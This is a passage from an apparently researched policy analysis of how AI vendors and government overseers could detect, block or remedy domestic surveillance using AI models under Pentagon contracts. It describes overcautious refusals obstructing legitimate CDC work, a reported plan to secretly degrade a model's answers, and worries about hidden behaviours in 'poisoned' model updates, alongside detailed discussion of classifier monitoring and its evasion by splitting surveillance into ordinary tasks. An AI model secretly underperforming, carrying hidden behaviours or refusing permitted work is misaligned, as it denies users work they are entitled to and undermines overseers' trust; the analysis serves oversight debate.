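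But OpenAI did not explain who holds the logs, or whether its researchers can read them or only receive alerts. It also did not say whether the researchers can see compartmented work, or tell uncleared colleagues about a problem. The phrase "in the loop" would fit whether the Pentagon agreed to all of this or to very little of it.

OpenAI could not fully verify compliance with the limit it published, even if it had every log. The March addition forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon probably reads it as forbidding only what is already illegal. OpenAI would need to know where the data came from and why the analyst wanted the answer. It would have to ask the department for both, so the claim that it can verify its red lines "independently" is too strong. OpenAI can probably check only a few things alone, such as which accounts use the model, how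 heavily they use it, and whether anyone openly asks for something prohibited.

OpenAI's engineers may learn things that aren't in any log. The Intercept found that the contract allows OpenAI to place them with combatant commands and in other "warfighting support settings". But their job there is to help the military use the model, and an engineer who began asking analysts what they were using it for might soon become unwelcome.

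OpenAI also expected to join a Pentagon working group with other AI companies and cloud providers. It described the group as a forum for discussing privacy and other subjects, and did not mention any power to inspect.

### What the released contracts reveal

The answers to these questions may be in the contract, but the government has redacted the section that seems most relevant. In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of documents from the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. In OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, only the heading of that section, "System Oversight", is visible. The section may give OpenAI a right to inspect logs, or it may only let the Pentagon supervise OpenAI's work.

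None of the released Google or xAI documents has an oversight section. This is weak evidence about what those companies can see on classified networks, because the government had not yet produced the agreements covering their models there. The government seems to have released nothing more by early December.

The same documents show that the Pentagon can share sensitive information with AI companies when it wants to. To guide product development, all four 2025 agreements allowed the companies to receive briefings on military missions and threats. The companies were also to brief the Pentagon on foreign actors, sometimes in classified settings. A vendor asking for auditors with security clearances could cite these terms as a precedent.

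Information about the Pentagon's access to Google's models comes from the press. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google's April amendment gives the Pentagon access through an API, which lets the department's software send requests to a model. An API can work in much the same way whether the model runs on Google's servers or on an isolated machine in a military building, so API access alone doesn't show who keeps the logs.

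In a court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. The site AIChief, summarizing a declaration by an Anthropic executive, reports that the company loses all access when a contractor runs Claude on an isolated government system. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the government was arguing that the company could disrupt military operations, but its account fits how isolated networks work.

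Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he did not know, according to *The Intercept*. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in March that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

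Surveillance is much easier to hide than an airstrike. If Amodei could not find out about an attack reported around the world, he had little chance of learning that an analyst had asked Claude to profile a private individual in Denver.

Anthropic's inability to see how its models are used in classified work now matters less than the same limitation at its competitors. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Military users were working with OpenAI's and xAI's models instead.

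### What government overseers can see

Official overseers have much better access than vendors. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand the department's records and question its staff, so an investigator could compare a model's log with the purchase order for the data and the case file that contains the model's answer. The defence secretary can block an inquiry that touches intelligence or sensitive operations, but Congress must then be told. An inspector general also has little reason to enforce a vendor's clause that is stricter than the law.

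The FISA Court relies on the government to report violations, as the NSA cases showed, and it has no authority over purchased data or collection under Executive Order 12333. If the Army used purchased phone location data to profile marchers, the court would probably never find out.

The intelligence committees can require briefings and documents, and the law requires agencies to keep them informed. For the most secret defence programmes, the defence secretary can limit notice to the chairs and senior minority members of a few committees. Secrecy also restricts what members can do with the information. In April 2026, Senator Wyden wanted to warn House members about abuses of Section 702 before a vote, so he published a letter that referred them to a second, classified letter (Eddington 2026, *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records*).

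The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified records and publish its findings after the government has reviewed them for classified information. Its mandate covers counterterrorism, so it excludes much of what an Army command or a counterintelligence unit might do with an AI model.

| Who is checking | What they can see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor running the model in its cloud | Possibly requests, accounts and answers | Source of the data and purpose of the request |
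| Vendor of a model on an isolated network | What the customer chooses to share | Almost everything |
| Pentagon inspector general | The department's records and staff | The defence secretary can block some inquiries |
| FISA Court | Government filings and sworn answers | Purchased data and Executive Order 12333 collection |
| Intelligence committees | Briefings and documents, some limited to a few members | Dependence on what agencies report |
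| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counterterrorism | Programmes with other purposes |

### The condition of the overseers in 2025 and 2026

Several of these bodies have lost staff, members or independence since January 2025. The privacy board, the worst affected, should have five members from both parties, but President Trump removed Democratic members in January 2025 and left one Republican, Beth Williams. The Record reports that without a quorum the board cannot open or close projects, though its staff can continue work it had already approved. It could probably not begin a review of language models on classified networks unless the subject fitted an existing project.

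Two of the dismissed members sued, and a judge reinstated them. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July 2025, finding no reason to treat them differently from members of other agencies whom Trump had removed. The case was still open in November 2026, when James called on the court to side with the members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Their chances have probably worsened, because in June the Supreme Court upheld the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member and struck down the law that protected commissioners from dismissal without cause (Uren, *Supreme Court Undermines Section 702*, 2026).

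Senator Wyden has questioned whether the board can still be impartial. After its favourable report on Section 702, he told people not to "fall for it", since Williams had worked for Trump's first administration. The board answered that its staff reports follow rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports both statements. Williams has also published an article urging Congress to renew Section 702. But the board's staff can still be critical. A later report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press*, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity".

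An assistant to the defence secretary used to run the Pentagon's privacy and civil liberties office. On 16 October 2025 Hegseth placed it under the Director of Administration and Management, according to the Department of War's *Building Trust and Value Through Accountability, Responsibility, and Excellence*. The department says the office's successor, the Oversight and Compliance Directorate, keeps the same missions and responsibilities, including oversight of intelligence activities. Its director can still go directly to the secretary or his deputy "as circumstances require", but the office's lower rank could matter when the director has to challenge a senior commander.

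In January 2025 Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. The Senate filled several federal oversight posts in August 2026, but some of the new officials took over agencies that the administration had "downsized or otherwise weakened" (Newhouse, 2026, *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which helps to oversee Section 702, had repeated staff cuts in 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*). It is unclear how many of the lost jobs involved compliance.

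Journalists and campaigners can sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how the AI contracts became public, but this is a slow way to learn about a breach. In March 2026 a judge gave the FBI until 10 April to process 28 pages about its violations of Section 702 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The FBI had finished reviewing the pages by 23 March, Eddington reports, but Cato received nothing until 13 April, two days before a scheduled vote on renewing the law. The government then released 14 heavily redacted pages and withheld the other 14.

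## Technical controls: what they can block or detect

Technical controls can stop a request before the model answers it or alert someone while the work is under way, whereas an auditor finds a breach after it has happened. OpenAI emphasized this advantage in February 2026. It wrote that other AI companies had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, while it would keep "full discretion" over its own safety stack. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". The two companies were competing for the same customer, so neither is a neutral judge.

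A lot depends on which control is meant and where the model runs.

| Control | How it works | Who can change it | On an isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines certain requests | The vendor, or anyone able to retrain the weights | Remain unless someone retrains the model |
| Classifiers | A separate program labels requests or answers | Whoever runs the servers | Work if the customer installs them; the vendor gets no alerts |
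| Account and volume limits | Software restricts who uses the model, and how much | Whoever manages the accounts | The customer sets them |
| Data and tool restrictions | The platform gives the model only approved databases and functions | The agency or its contractor | Work if the customer keeps them |
| Vendor-run hosting | Every request passes through the vendor's software | The vendor and the cloud company | Unavailable |
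| Suspension of service | The vendor closes accounts or stops answering | The vendor | Unavailable |

### Surveillance as a series of ordinary tasks

Suppose an Army command wants a file on everyone who attended a march. Its analysts ask a model to translate some posts from Spanish, match names in a church newsletter with property records, sort a list of dates, and summarize twelve documents about one man. The analysts don't have to disguise anything, because such work is normally done in small tasks like these. A rescue team looking for people missing after a hurricane could send the same four requests.

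Whether a request is permitted depends on whose data the command has, how it got the data and why it wants the answer. The model usually receives none of this information. An auditor with the same log could ask to see a purchase order or a warrant, but a control that acts on each request has to classify it within seconds, from the text alone.

A model can also go further than its user meant it to. Amodei told the Pentagon that using Claude for domestic surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This could happen to the Lisbon target's cousin in Denver.

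Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company has never tested Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The company gave this as a reason for banning that use. Anthropic therefore had no test results showing how reliably Claude would do such work or where it would go wrong.

### Trained refusals and models for government

A vendor trains a model to refuse by giving it many examples of requests it should decline and rewarding it for declining them. This produces a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so the model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another.

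Trained refusals work best when a request reveals its purpose. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help rank enemy fighters for drone strikes. A model might also refuse to list marchers by their political views. But a request to summarize twelve documents doesn't reveal its purpose, and a model that refused such requests would be useless for most office work.

Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Disease researchers presumably ask questions that would look alarming from a member of the public. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked promptly with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested the CDC was unhappy with the result.

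Anthropic makes a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. It trained them to work with classified material that a commercial Claude might refuse to handle. The Pentagon began using them through contractors' platforms in March 2025. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans.

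A model sold for foreign intelligence work has to read intercepted messages, identify the people in them and map their contacts. Training it to refuse the same work on Americans would be difficult, because the only difference in the text may be an area code or the name of a town. A vendor that makes its model more useful for foreign intelligence can therefore rely less on refusals to prevent domestic surveillance.

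A refusal is at least visible to the person who gets it, while a subtly worse answer may go unnoticed. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to subtly worsen Claude Fable 5's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the company changed course after criticism. The plan involved a commercial product and had nothing to do with surveillance, but an intelligence agency would have good reason to reject a model that might secretly give it worse answers. A contract could reasonably require the model to either answer normally or refuse openly.

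### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on a Pentagon contract document that described "OpenAI Mission Models", which would be "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to test and refine these models for the department. The document was labelled version P00003 of the 2025 agreement and was not marked as a draft. The Intercept had sued only for final, signed contracts. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number.

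OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the department proposed the phrase in an earlier draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The government lawyer who had confirmed that the document was the signed version withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer later promised to send the correct version but gave no date.

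A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would still be true if the two sides had signed a contract containing the phrase and later replaced the wording, but Evans's denial would then be false. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply them. The amendment of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

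Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could instead describe a model that refuses only prohibited requests, if those are rare. If one request in 10,000 were prohibited, such a model would refuse 0.01% of requests. But no model can identify prohibited surveillance that precisely, and the simplest way for a vendor to meet a low target is to make the model refuse fewer requests of every kind.

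OpenAI has also promised not to give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. That promise sets no minimum for refusals, so a Mission Model could have safety training and still refuse almost nothing.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier scores each request or answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the exchange or alert a reviewer. A classifier is easier to adjust than a trained refusal because the operator can update it without retraining the main model.

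The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The scores could still help the government's own overseers. An inspector general would probably learn more from the thousand highest-scoring prompts than from a thousand chosen at random.

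Even a good classifier could raise far more false alarms than correct alerts if prohibited requests are rare. Suppose a classified network carries a million requests a day, and 100 of them (one in 10,000) are prohibited. A classifier that detects 90% of the prohibited requests raises 90 correct alerts and misses ten. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 permitted requests, it raises 9,999 false alarms. Reviewers then have 10,089 alerts to check, and fewer than 1% of them are correct.

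Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours a day, a full day's work for about 210 people, all with security clearances. If the network runs all week and the reviewers work five days, the agency would need nearly 300 of them.

The operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the classifier will then miss more prohibited requests. The figures below are also invented.

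| Prohibited requests detected | Permitted requests flagged | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Prohibited requests missed | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 10 | 210 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 1,070 | 6.5% | 30 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 150 | 33% | 50 | 3 |

OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers it relies on to verify compliance with its red lines, and does not say how many people review the alerts. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the company would catch most breaches or very few.

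A second, slower model could check each alert before a person sees it. If it discarded 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real alerts, about 585 alerts would remain each day in the original example, which about twelve reviewers could handle. This estimate assumes that the two models make mistakes for different reasons. If the classifier wrongly flagged a summary of bank records because it lacked access to the warrant covering them, the second model would lack access to it too.

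Scoring requests together would also help. Two hundred summaries about two hundred residents of one town look much more like surveillance than any single summary does. If the million requests came from 20,000 accounts and the classifier scored each account's whole day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 200 false alarms a day. Each would take longer to check, perhaps an hour, but 25 people could check them all.

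All these examples assume that the classifier only raises alerts. If the original version blocked what it flagged, it would stop almost 10,000 permitted requests every day, some of them during military operations, and no commander should be expected to accept that. A vendor would therefore probably have to let most doubtful requests through and investigate them after the analyst had the answer.

### Counting people instead of judging purposes

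Software is much better at counting than at judging an analyst's purpose. Suppose the contract allows profiles of no more than 50 people in the United States in any one case. The platform requires an analyst to open a case before the model can produce a profile, and it creates a separate record for each person. If she requests a 51st profile, the platform blocks the request until a named official approves it, whether or not the march was a legitimate subject for the Army.

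Reviewers would also have far less to do. If analysts opened 2,000 cases a month and 1% of them reached the cap, there would be 20 alerts a month, so one reviewer could spend a whole working day on each. An accurate count would prove that the unit had reached the cap, whereas a classifier's score is only grounds for suspicion.

The cap needs to define a profile. A page headed with one person's name clearly counts, but a table with one line on each of 300 people is less clear. The software also needs a rule for people whose location is unknown. The safest rule would count everyone unless the file documents a reason to think the person is abroad.

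A cap addresses large-scale profiling, the danger that language models have increased most. It would not detect an employee who looks up one former girlfriend, or show whether a case involving forty people was proper. It could also work on an isolated network without the vendor's help. Only the totals would have to leave the network, and they could if the parties agreed in advance to treat them as unclassified.

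### Limits on accounts, data and tools

Some controls work without judging the content of a request. The operator can refuse accounts to excluded offices or limit how much each account uses the model. With a limit of 200 requests a day, an analyst who needed one request per person would take 50 days to profile 10,000 marchers, which would give overseers more time to notice.

A limit on request volume could hinder surveillance, but it could also hinder a unit translating the contents of captured hard drives, or anyone using agents. The operator would have to grant exceptions, and it could give one to a surveillance project. If analysts reach the model through a contractor's platform, the contractor usually manages the accounts, so the AI company may not know who has an exception.

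Restrictions on data address the problem more directly. If the platform doesn't connect the model to purchased location records, an analyst has to find and copy them by hand. If there is a connection, it can, for example, mask Americans' names until the analyst gives a reason for seeing them, or return only one person's record at a time. Restrictions on tools work similarly. An agent with no web access can't collect the marchers' social media posts, and one without a bulk search function can't search for 10,000 names at once.

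The FBI's searches for Americans fell steeply after it changed a default setting and tightened its rules on batch searches. That suggests this kind of design matters, although the fall had other causes too.

These restrictions are part of the platform, so they don't depend on a connection to the vendor. But the agency or its contractor can loosen them by changing a setting, and the vendor might never know. A contract could specify the settings and require someone to check them whenever the Pentagon approves a new model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon already test each new version of Claude before approving it, so this would add a step to an existing process.

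### Keeping the model in the vendor's cloud

OpenAI's agreement covers only cloud use. The company says it will not put its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI is right that running its own controls protects better than a usage policy alone.

It is less clear what OpenAI may do with those controls. The published extract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". If a classifier blocked a lawful request, OpenAI could argue that the classifier was one of those protocols, and the Pentagon could reply that its operational requirements come first.

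The Pentagon had already asked for "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that this meant OpenAI could not impose restrictions there for moral or technical reasons. If the similar phrase in the classified contract has the same effect, OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack would not let it block a lawful but prohibited use. OpenAI has published too little of the contract to settle this. Its right to run classifiers that only raise alerts is probably more secure, particularly since the June presidential memorandum told agencies to prevent companies from blocking AI systems that agency staff depend on.

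### Can a vendor shut off a deployed model?

A vendor can shut off a model that it hosts itself. After the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access, Anthropic said on 12 June 2026 that it would "abruptly disable" its most advanced models for all users, according to a news agency report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). Cutting off an Army command over one surveillance project could be similarly broad, because the command would lose the model for all its other work too.

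On 2 March the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. In a court declaration dated 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch", Axios reported. An executive said in a sworn statement that a deployed model is a fixed copy, which the company cannot alter or shut down. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. The government also conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the department's consent, but said an audit was under way, according to S&P Global.

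Michael's next declaration, dated 24 March, left out the claim about a shutoff and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that nobody can update Claude piece by piece like ordinary software. Anthropic must train a complete replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test how that model responds to realistic prompts before they approve it.

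Those tests should catch a model that refuses too much routine work. They are less likely to catch a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so the Pentagon had some reason to worry about updates. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United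 States Department of War*).

A model trained to refuse some requests could decline one in the middle of an operation without the vendor doing anything. Katsas's fear could therefore come true even if Anthropic has no way to reach a deployed model. The best protection is to test the model's refusals on realistic military tasks beforehand.

Anthropic argued in its defence that it posed no threat to military operations because it could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with Claude. For the same reason, it could not detect or block domestic surveillance, which made its own limit hard to enforce. A vendor that could shut off its model could enforce its terms much better, but it would also fit Michael's description of a supplier with a veto over military operations. OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack in the cloud, so it may well have more power to interrupt the Pentagon's work than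 Anthropic had.

Suspending only the profiling of people in the United States would meet part of the Pentagon's objection, because translation, logistics and everything else would keep running. The vendor could turn off the profiling directly in its own cloud, but on an isolated network it would have to ask the agency to do so.

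## Legal remedies once a breach is known

If an Army command makes 900 profiles in a month under a contract that allows 50, and the AI company's executives learn of it from their auditor, the company can complain, suspend the service, end the contract or sue. How much it can achieve depends mostly on the kind of contract it signed. If the Army uses its model through another company's platform, it may have no contract with the government.

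### Ordinary contracts and "other transactions"

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses. The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs disputes over these purchases. The regulation does not cover agreements called "other transactions", which Congress lets the Pentagon use for research, prototypes and some production. The Pentagon's guide says the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to them either, so any procedure for disputes has to be in the agreement itself, as Tillipman explains.

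OpenAI did not say in February which kind of contract it had signed. It was probably an "other transaction" agreement, because a 27 February document that The Intercept obtained amends the company's 2025 award, which was an agreement of that kind. According to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, outsiders find these agreements hard to track, partly because the government's main spending website does not have to list them.

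| | Ordinary procurement contract | Other transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for disputes | Contract Disputes Act | Whatever the parties agreed |
| Who hears the case | A board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims | Probably the Court of Federal Claims |
| Duty to keep working during a dispute | Usually | Depends on the agreement |
| A ruling on what a clause means, without a claim for money | Sometimes | Probably not |
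| Vendor's right to terminate | Rarely written in | Negotiable |

### Complaining and suspending service

Under an ordinary contract, the company would first send a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. If the claim is for more than $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide it or to set a later date for the decision. The officer works for the department that made the profiles, and may lack access to the programme if it is compartmented. If the officer refuses the claim, the company has 90 days to appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals or a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

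Meanwhile, the contractor usually has to keep the model running. The standard disputes clause requires contractors to "proceed diligently" while a claim "arising under" the contract is pending. That wording may not cover a claim that the customer broke a promise, but the Pentagon can use a longer version of the clause that does.

A contractor can stop work if the government's breach is serious enough. In *Malone v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court excused a contractor who had stopped painting military housing, because the government had misled him about the quality of work it would accept. But if a judge later decides that the breach was minor or that there was none, the company would be in default and might have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. If the two sides disagree about what "surveillance" means, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to continue providing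 the model.

An other transaction agreement could give the vendor a right to suspend only the profiling of people in the United States. This right would have been easier to obtain before the presidential memorandum of June 2026 discouraged such powers.

A company that sold through a contractor generally can't file its own claim against the government. It can ask the contractor to file one on its behalf, or sue the contractor for breaking the agreement between them. Suing the contractor is stronger in one respect, because a court can order a private company to stop doing something more readily than it can order the Army to. But the government could step in and object that the case would expose secrets.

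### Could OpenAI terminate?

OpenAI gave a one-line answer to the question of what would happen if the government broke the terms: "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms."

In ordinary procurement, the government can end a contract at any time, while the contractor has no matching right and usually has to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI may well have negotiated better terms in an "other transaction" agreement, but Washington Technology notes that the company has not disclosed its terms on notice, cure and disputes. A cure period gives a party accused of a breach time to fix it, often 30 days. During that time, the command could finish its 900 profiles, stop, and report that it had cured the breach.

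OpenAI would also have to prove a breach, and the word "intentionally" in its March wording makes that harder. If OpenAI quit the contract and a court later agreed with the Pentagon, OpenAI would be the party in breach.

The company's claim is therefore plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it. Even the text of the agreement is in dispute, as in the argument over The Intercept's "minimal refusal rates" document.

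Termination also comes late and leaves the 900 profiles in the Army's files. A contract could require the department to delete anything made in breach and have a named official certify the deletion. Such a clause would have to apply after termination, and the company would need someone with a security clearance to verify the deletion.

A company's threat to leave gives it some leverage while the department depends on a single model. Moving classified work off Anthropic's models took the Pentagon more than six months in 2026, and a commander who expected a similar gap might hesitate to break a clause. The next move should be quicker because the Pentagon now has agreements with more companies. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, lists eight whose agreements for classified networks were announced on 1 May: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web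 Services and Oracle. They do not all make competing models, but the Pentagon said one purpose was to avoid dependence on any single vendor. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want".

If every supplier's contract had the same ban, the department could not avoid it by switching suppliers. A single company can't arrange that, and an agreement among competitors to insist on the same terms could raise antitrust problems.

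### Compelled supply

The government might also refuse to let a supplier leave. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The administration would most likely rely on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026.

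The act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders, which the Pentagon does routinely. He can also make a company accept orders, and can allocate its services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to decide how far it extends.

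If the government demanded the same model without the limits, it would argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms. The company would answer that an unrestricted model is a product it does not sell. The act's regulations help the company a little, since they let it reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can override those exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is sure to win, and that the broad allocation power arguably favours the government.

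A demand to retrain the model so that it stops refusing would be harder to defend. It looks much more like an order for a new product, and the company could argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will say. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said either demand would be "without precedent" under the act.

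Refusing an order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. The order would remove only the vendor's additional limits on surveillance, and the Fourth Amendment and FISA would still apply. If the model runs on an isolated network, the government might not need an order, because it already has a copy of the model.

It is unclear whether this power still exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says that most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill to amend the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration directed money under the act to a gas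 pipeline in October, but Congress could have approved those funds earlier.

### Suing for breach

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Tucker Act gives that consent for contract claims and sends those above $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. Anthropic's lawsuits in 2026 challenged the government's retaliation against the company, but did not allege that anyone had broken a limit on use.

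Money is an awkward remedy for surveillance because the company may have no financial loss to recover. Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the Army paid $2 for each profile (an invented price), the company earned $1,700 from the 850 profiles the Army should not have made. The company could argue that the breach damaged its reputation, but courts usually find such losses too speculative.

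The government might get the case dismissed before the court considers damages. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), a State Department employee claimed that his employer had broken a promise to keep a mediation confidential. A federal appeals court held that the Tucker Act did not cover his claim, because nothing in the agreement suggested that the parties expected money damages for a breach. The government could raise the same objection to a claim that it had broken a contractual ban on surveillance.

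A vendor can address this by setting the damages for a breach in the contract, such as $10,000 for each profile over the limit, or $8.5 million here. Courts enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if they are a punishment. The vendor would have to show some basis for the number, perhaps the customers it expected to lose.

Even a judgment of $8.5 million might not affect the Army's budget, because a standing Treasury fund pays most judgments against the government. The Contract Disputes Act requires the agency to reimburse the fund, but that requirement doesn't apply to judgments on "other transaction" agreements.

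The company probably most wants a court to order the government to stop the breach. Federal district courts can halt unlawful government conduct, but they generally refuse to enforce a contract against the government, because Congress sent those cases to the Court of Federal Claims. A company can get around this only in narrow circumstances. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit let a company ask a district court to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data, because the company relied on property rights and a trade secrets law instead of its contract. An AI company could try something similar if the Army had stolen its weights. But if its only complaint is that the Army broke a clause on profiling, it would be asking the court to enforce the contract, which district courts generally refuse to do.

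The company also generally couldn't argue that the profiles violated the marchers' Fourth Amendment rights, as Washington Technology points out, because those rights belong to the marchers. But it could argue that breaking the law also broke the contract, which is the one real advantage of a clause that only repeats existing law.

Ordinary procurement contracts allow an intermediate remedy. Once the contracting officer has rejected a claim, the Court of Federal Claims can sometimes declare what a disputed term means without awarding money. A ruling that "surveillance" includes analyzing purchased data would be worth more to the vendor than $1,700, even if it came a year or two after the march. A company with an other transaction agreement would probably have to get such a ruling from an arbitrator named in the agreement.

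Secrecy could end any of these cases. The Navy cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991, and the contractors said they had fallen behind because the government withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not test that claim without exposing military secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit, so the contractors kept the money the Navy had already paid and neither side got any more. The same outcome would be a defeat for an AI company that wants a ruling against the Pentagon.

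### Copyright claims

A software company whose customer exceeds its licence often sues for copyright infringement, which can bring an injunction and large damages. Most of these remedies are unavailable against the federal government. Under section 1498 of Title 28, a copyright owner can sue the United States only in the Court of Federal Claims and only for money. The same rule protects contractors who copy something with the government's authorization.

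*Bitmanagement Software v. United States* shows that a vendor can win a copyright claim against the government for breaking a licence condition but recover far less than it sought. The Navy had agreed to use a tracking program to limit how many people ran Bitmanagement's 3D graphics software at once, but then copied the software onto more than 400,000 computers without tracking it properly. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that the tracking was a condition of the licence, so the Navy had infringed the copyright. Bitmanagement asked for about $86 million and was awarded $154,400, based on what the Navy would have paid for its actual use.

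An AI company would have a weaker copyright claim. If the model runs in the company's own cloud, the Army sends requests and never copies the weights. On an isolated network the Army does have a copy, but whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled. The contract would also have to make the ban on surveillance a condition of the licence, and even then a court might find that profiling marchers has nothing to do with copying.

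### Why the people profiled can't enforce the contract

The marchers have the strongest grievance, but they didn't sign the contract. Courts let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit that person directly. A marcher could argue that the only purpose of a ban on profiling people in the United States is to protect those people. The government would reply that the clause protects the vendor's reputation, and that nobody intended to give more than 300 million people a right to sue.

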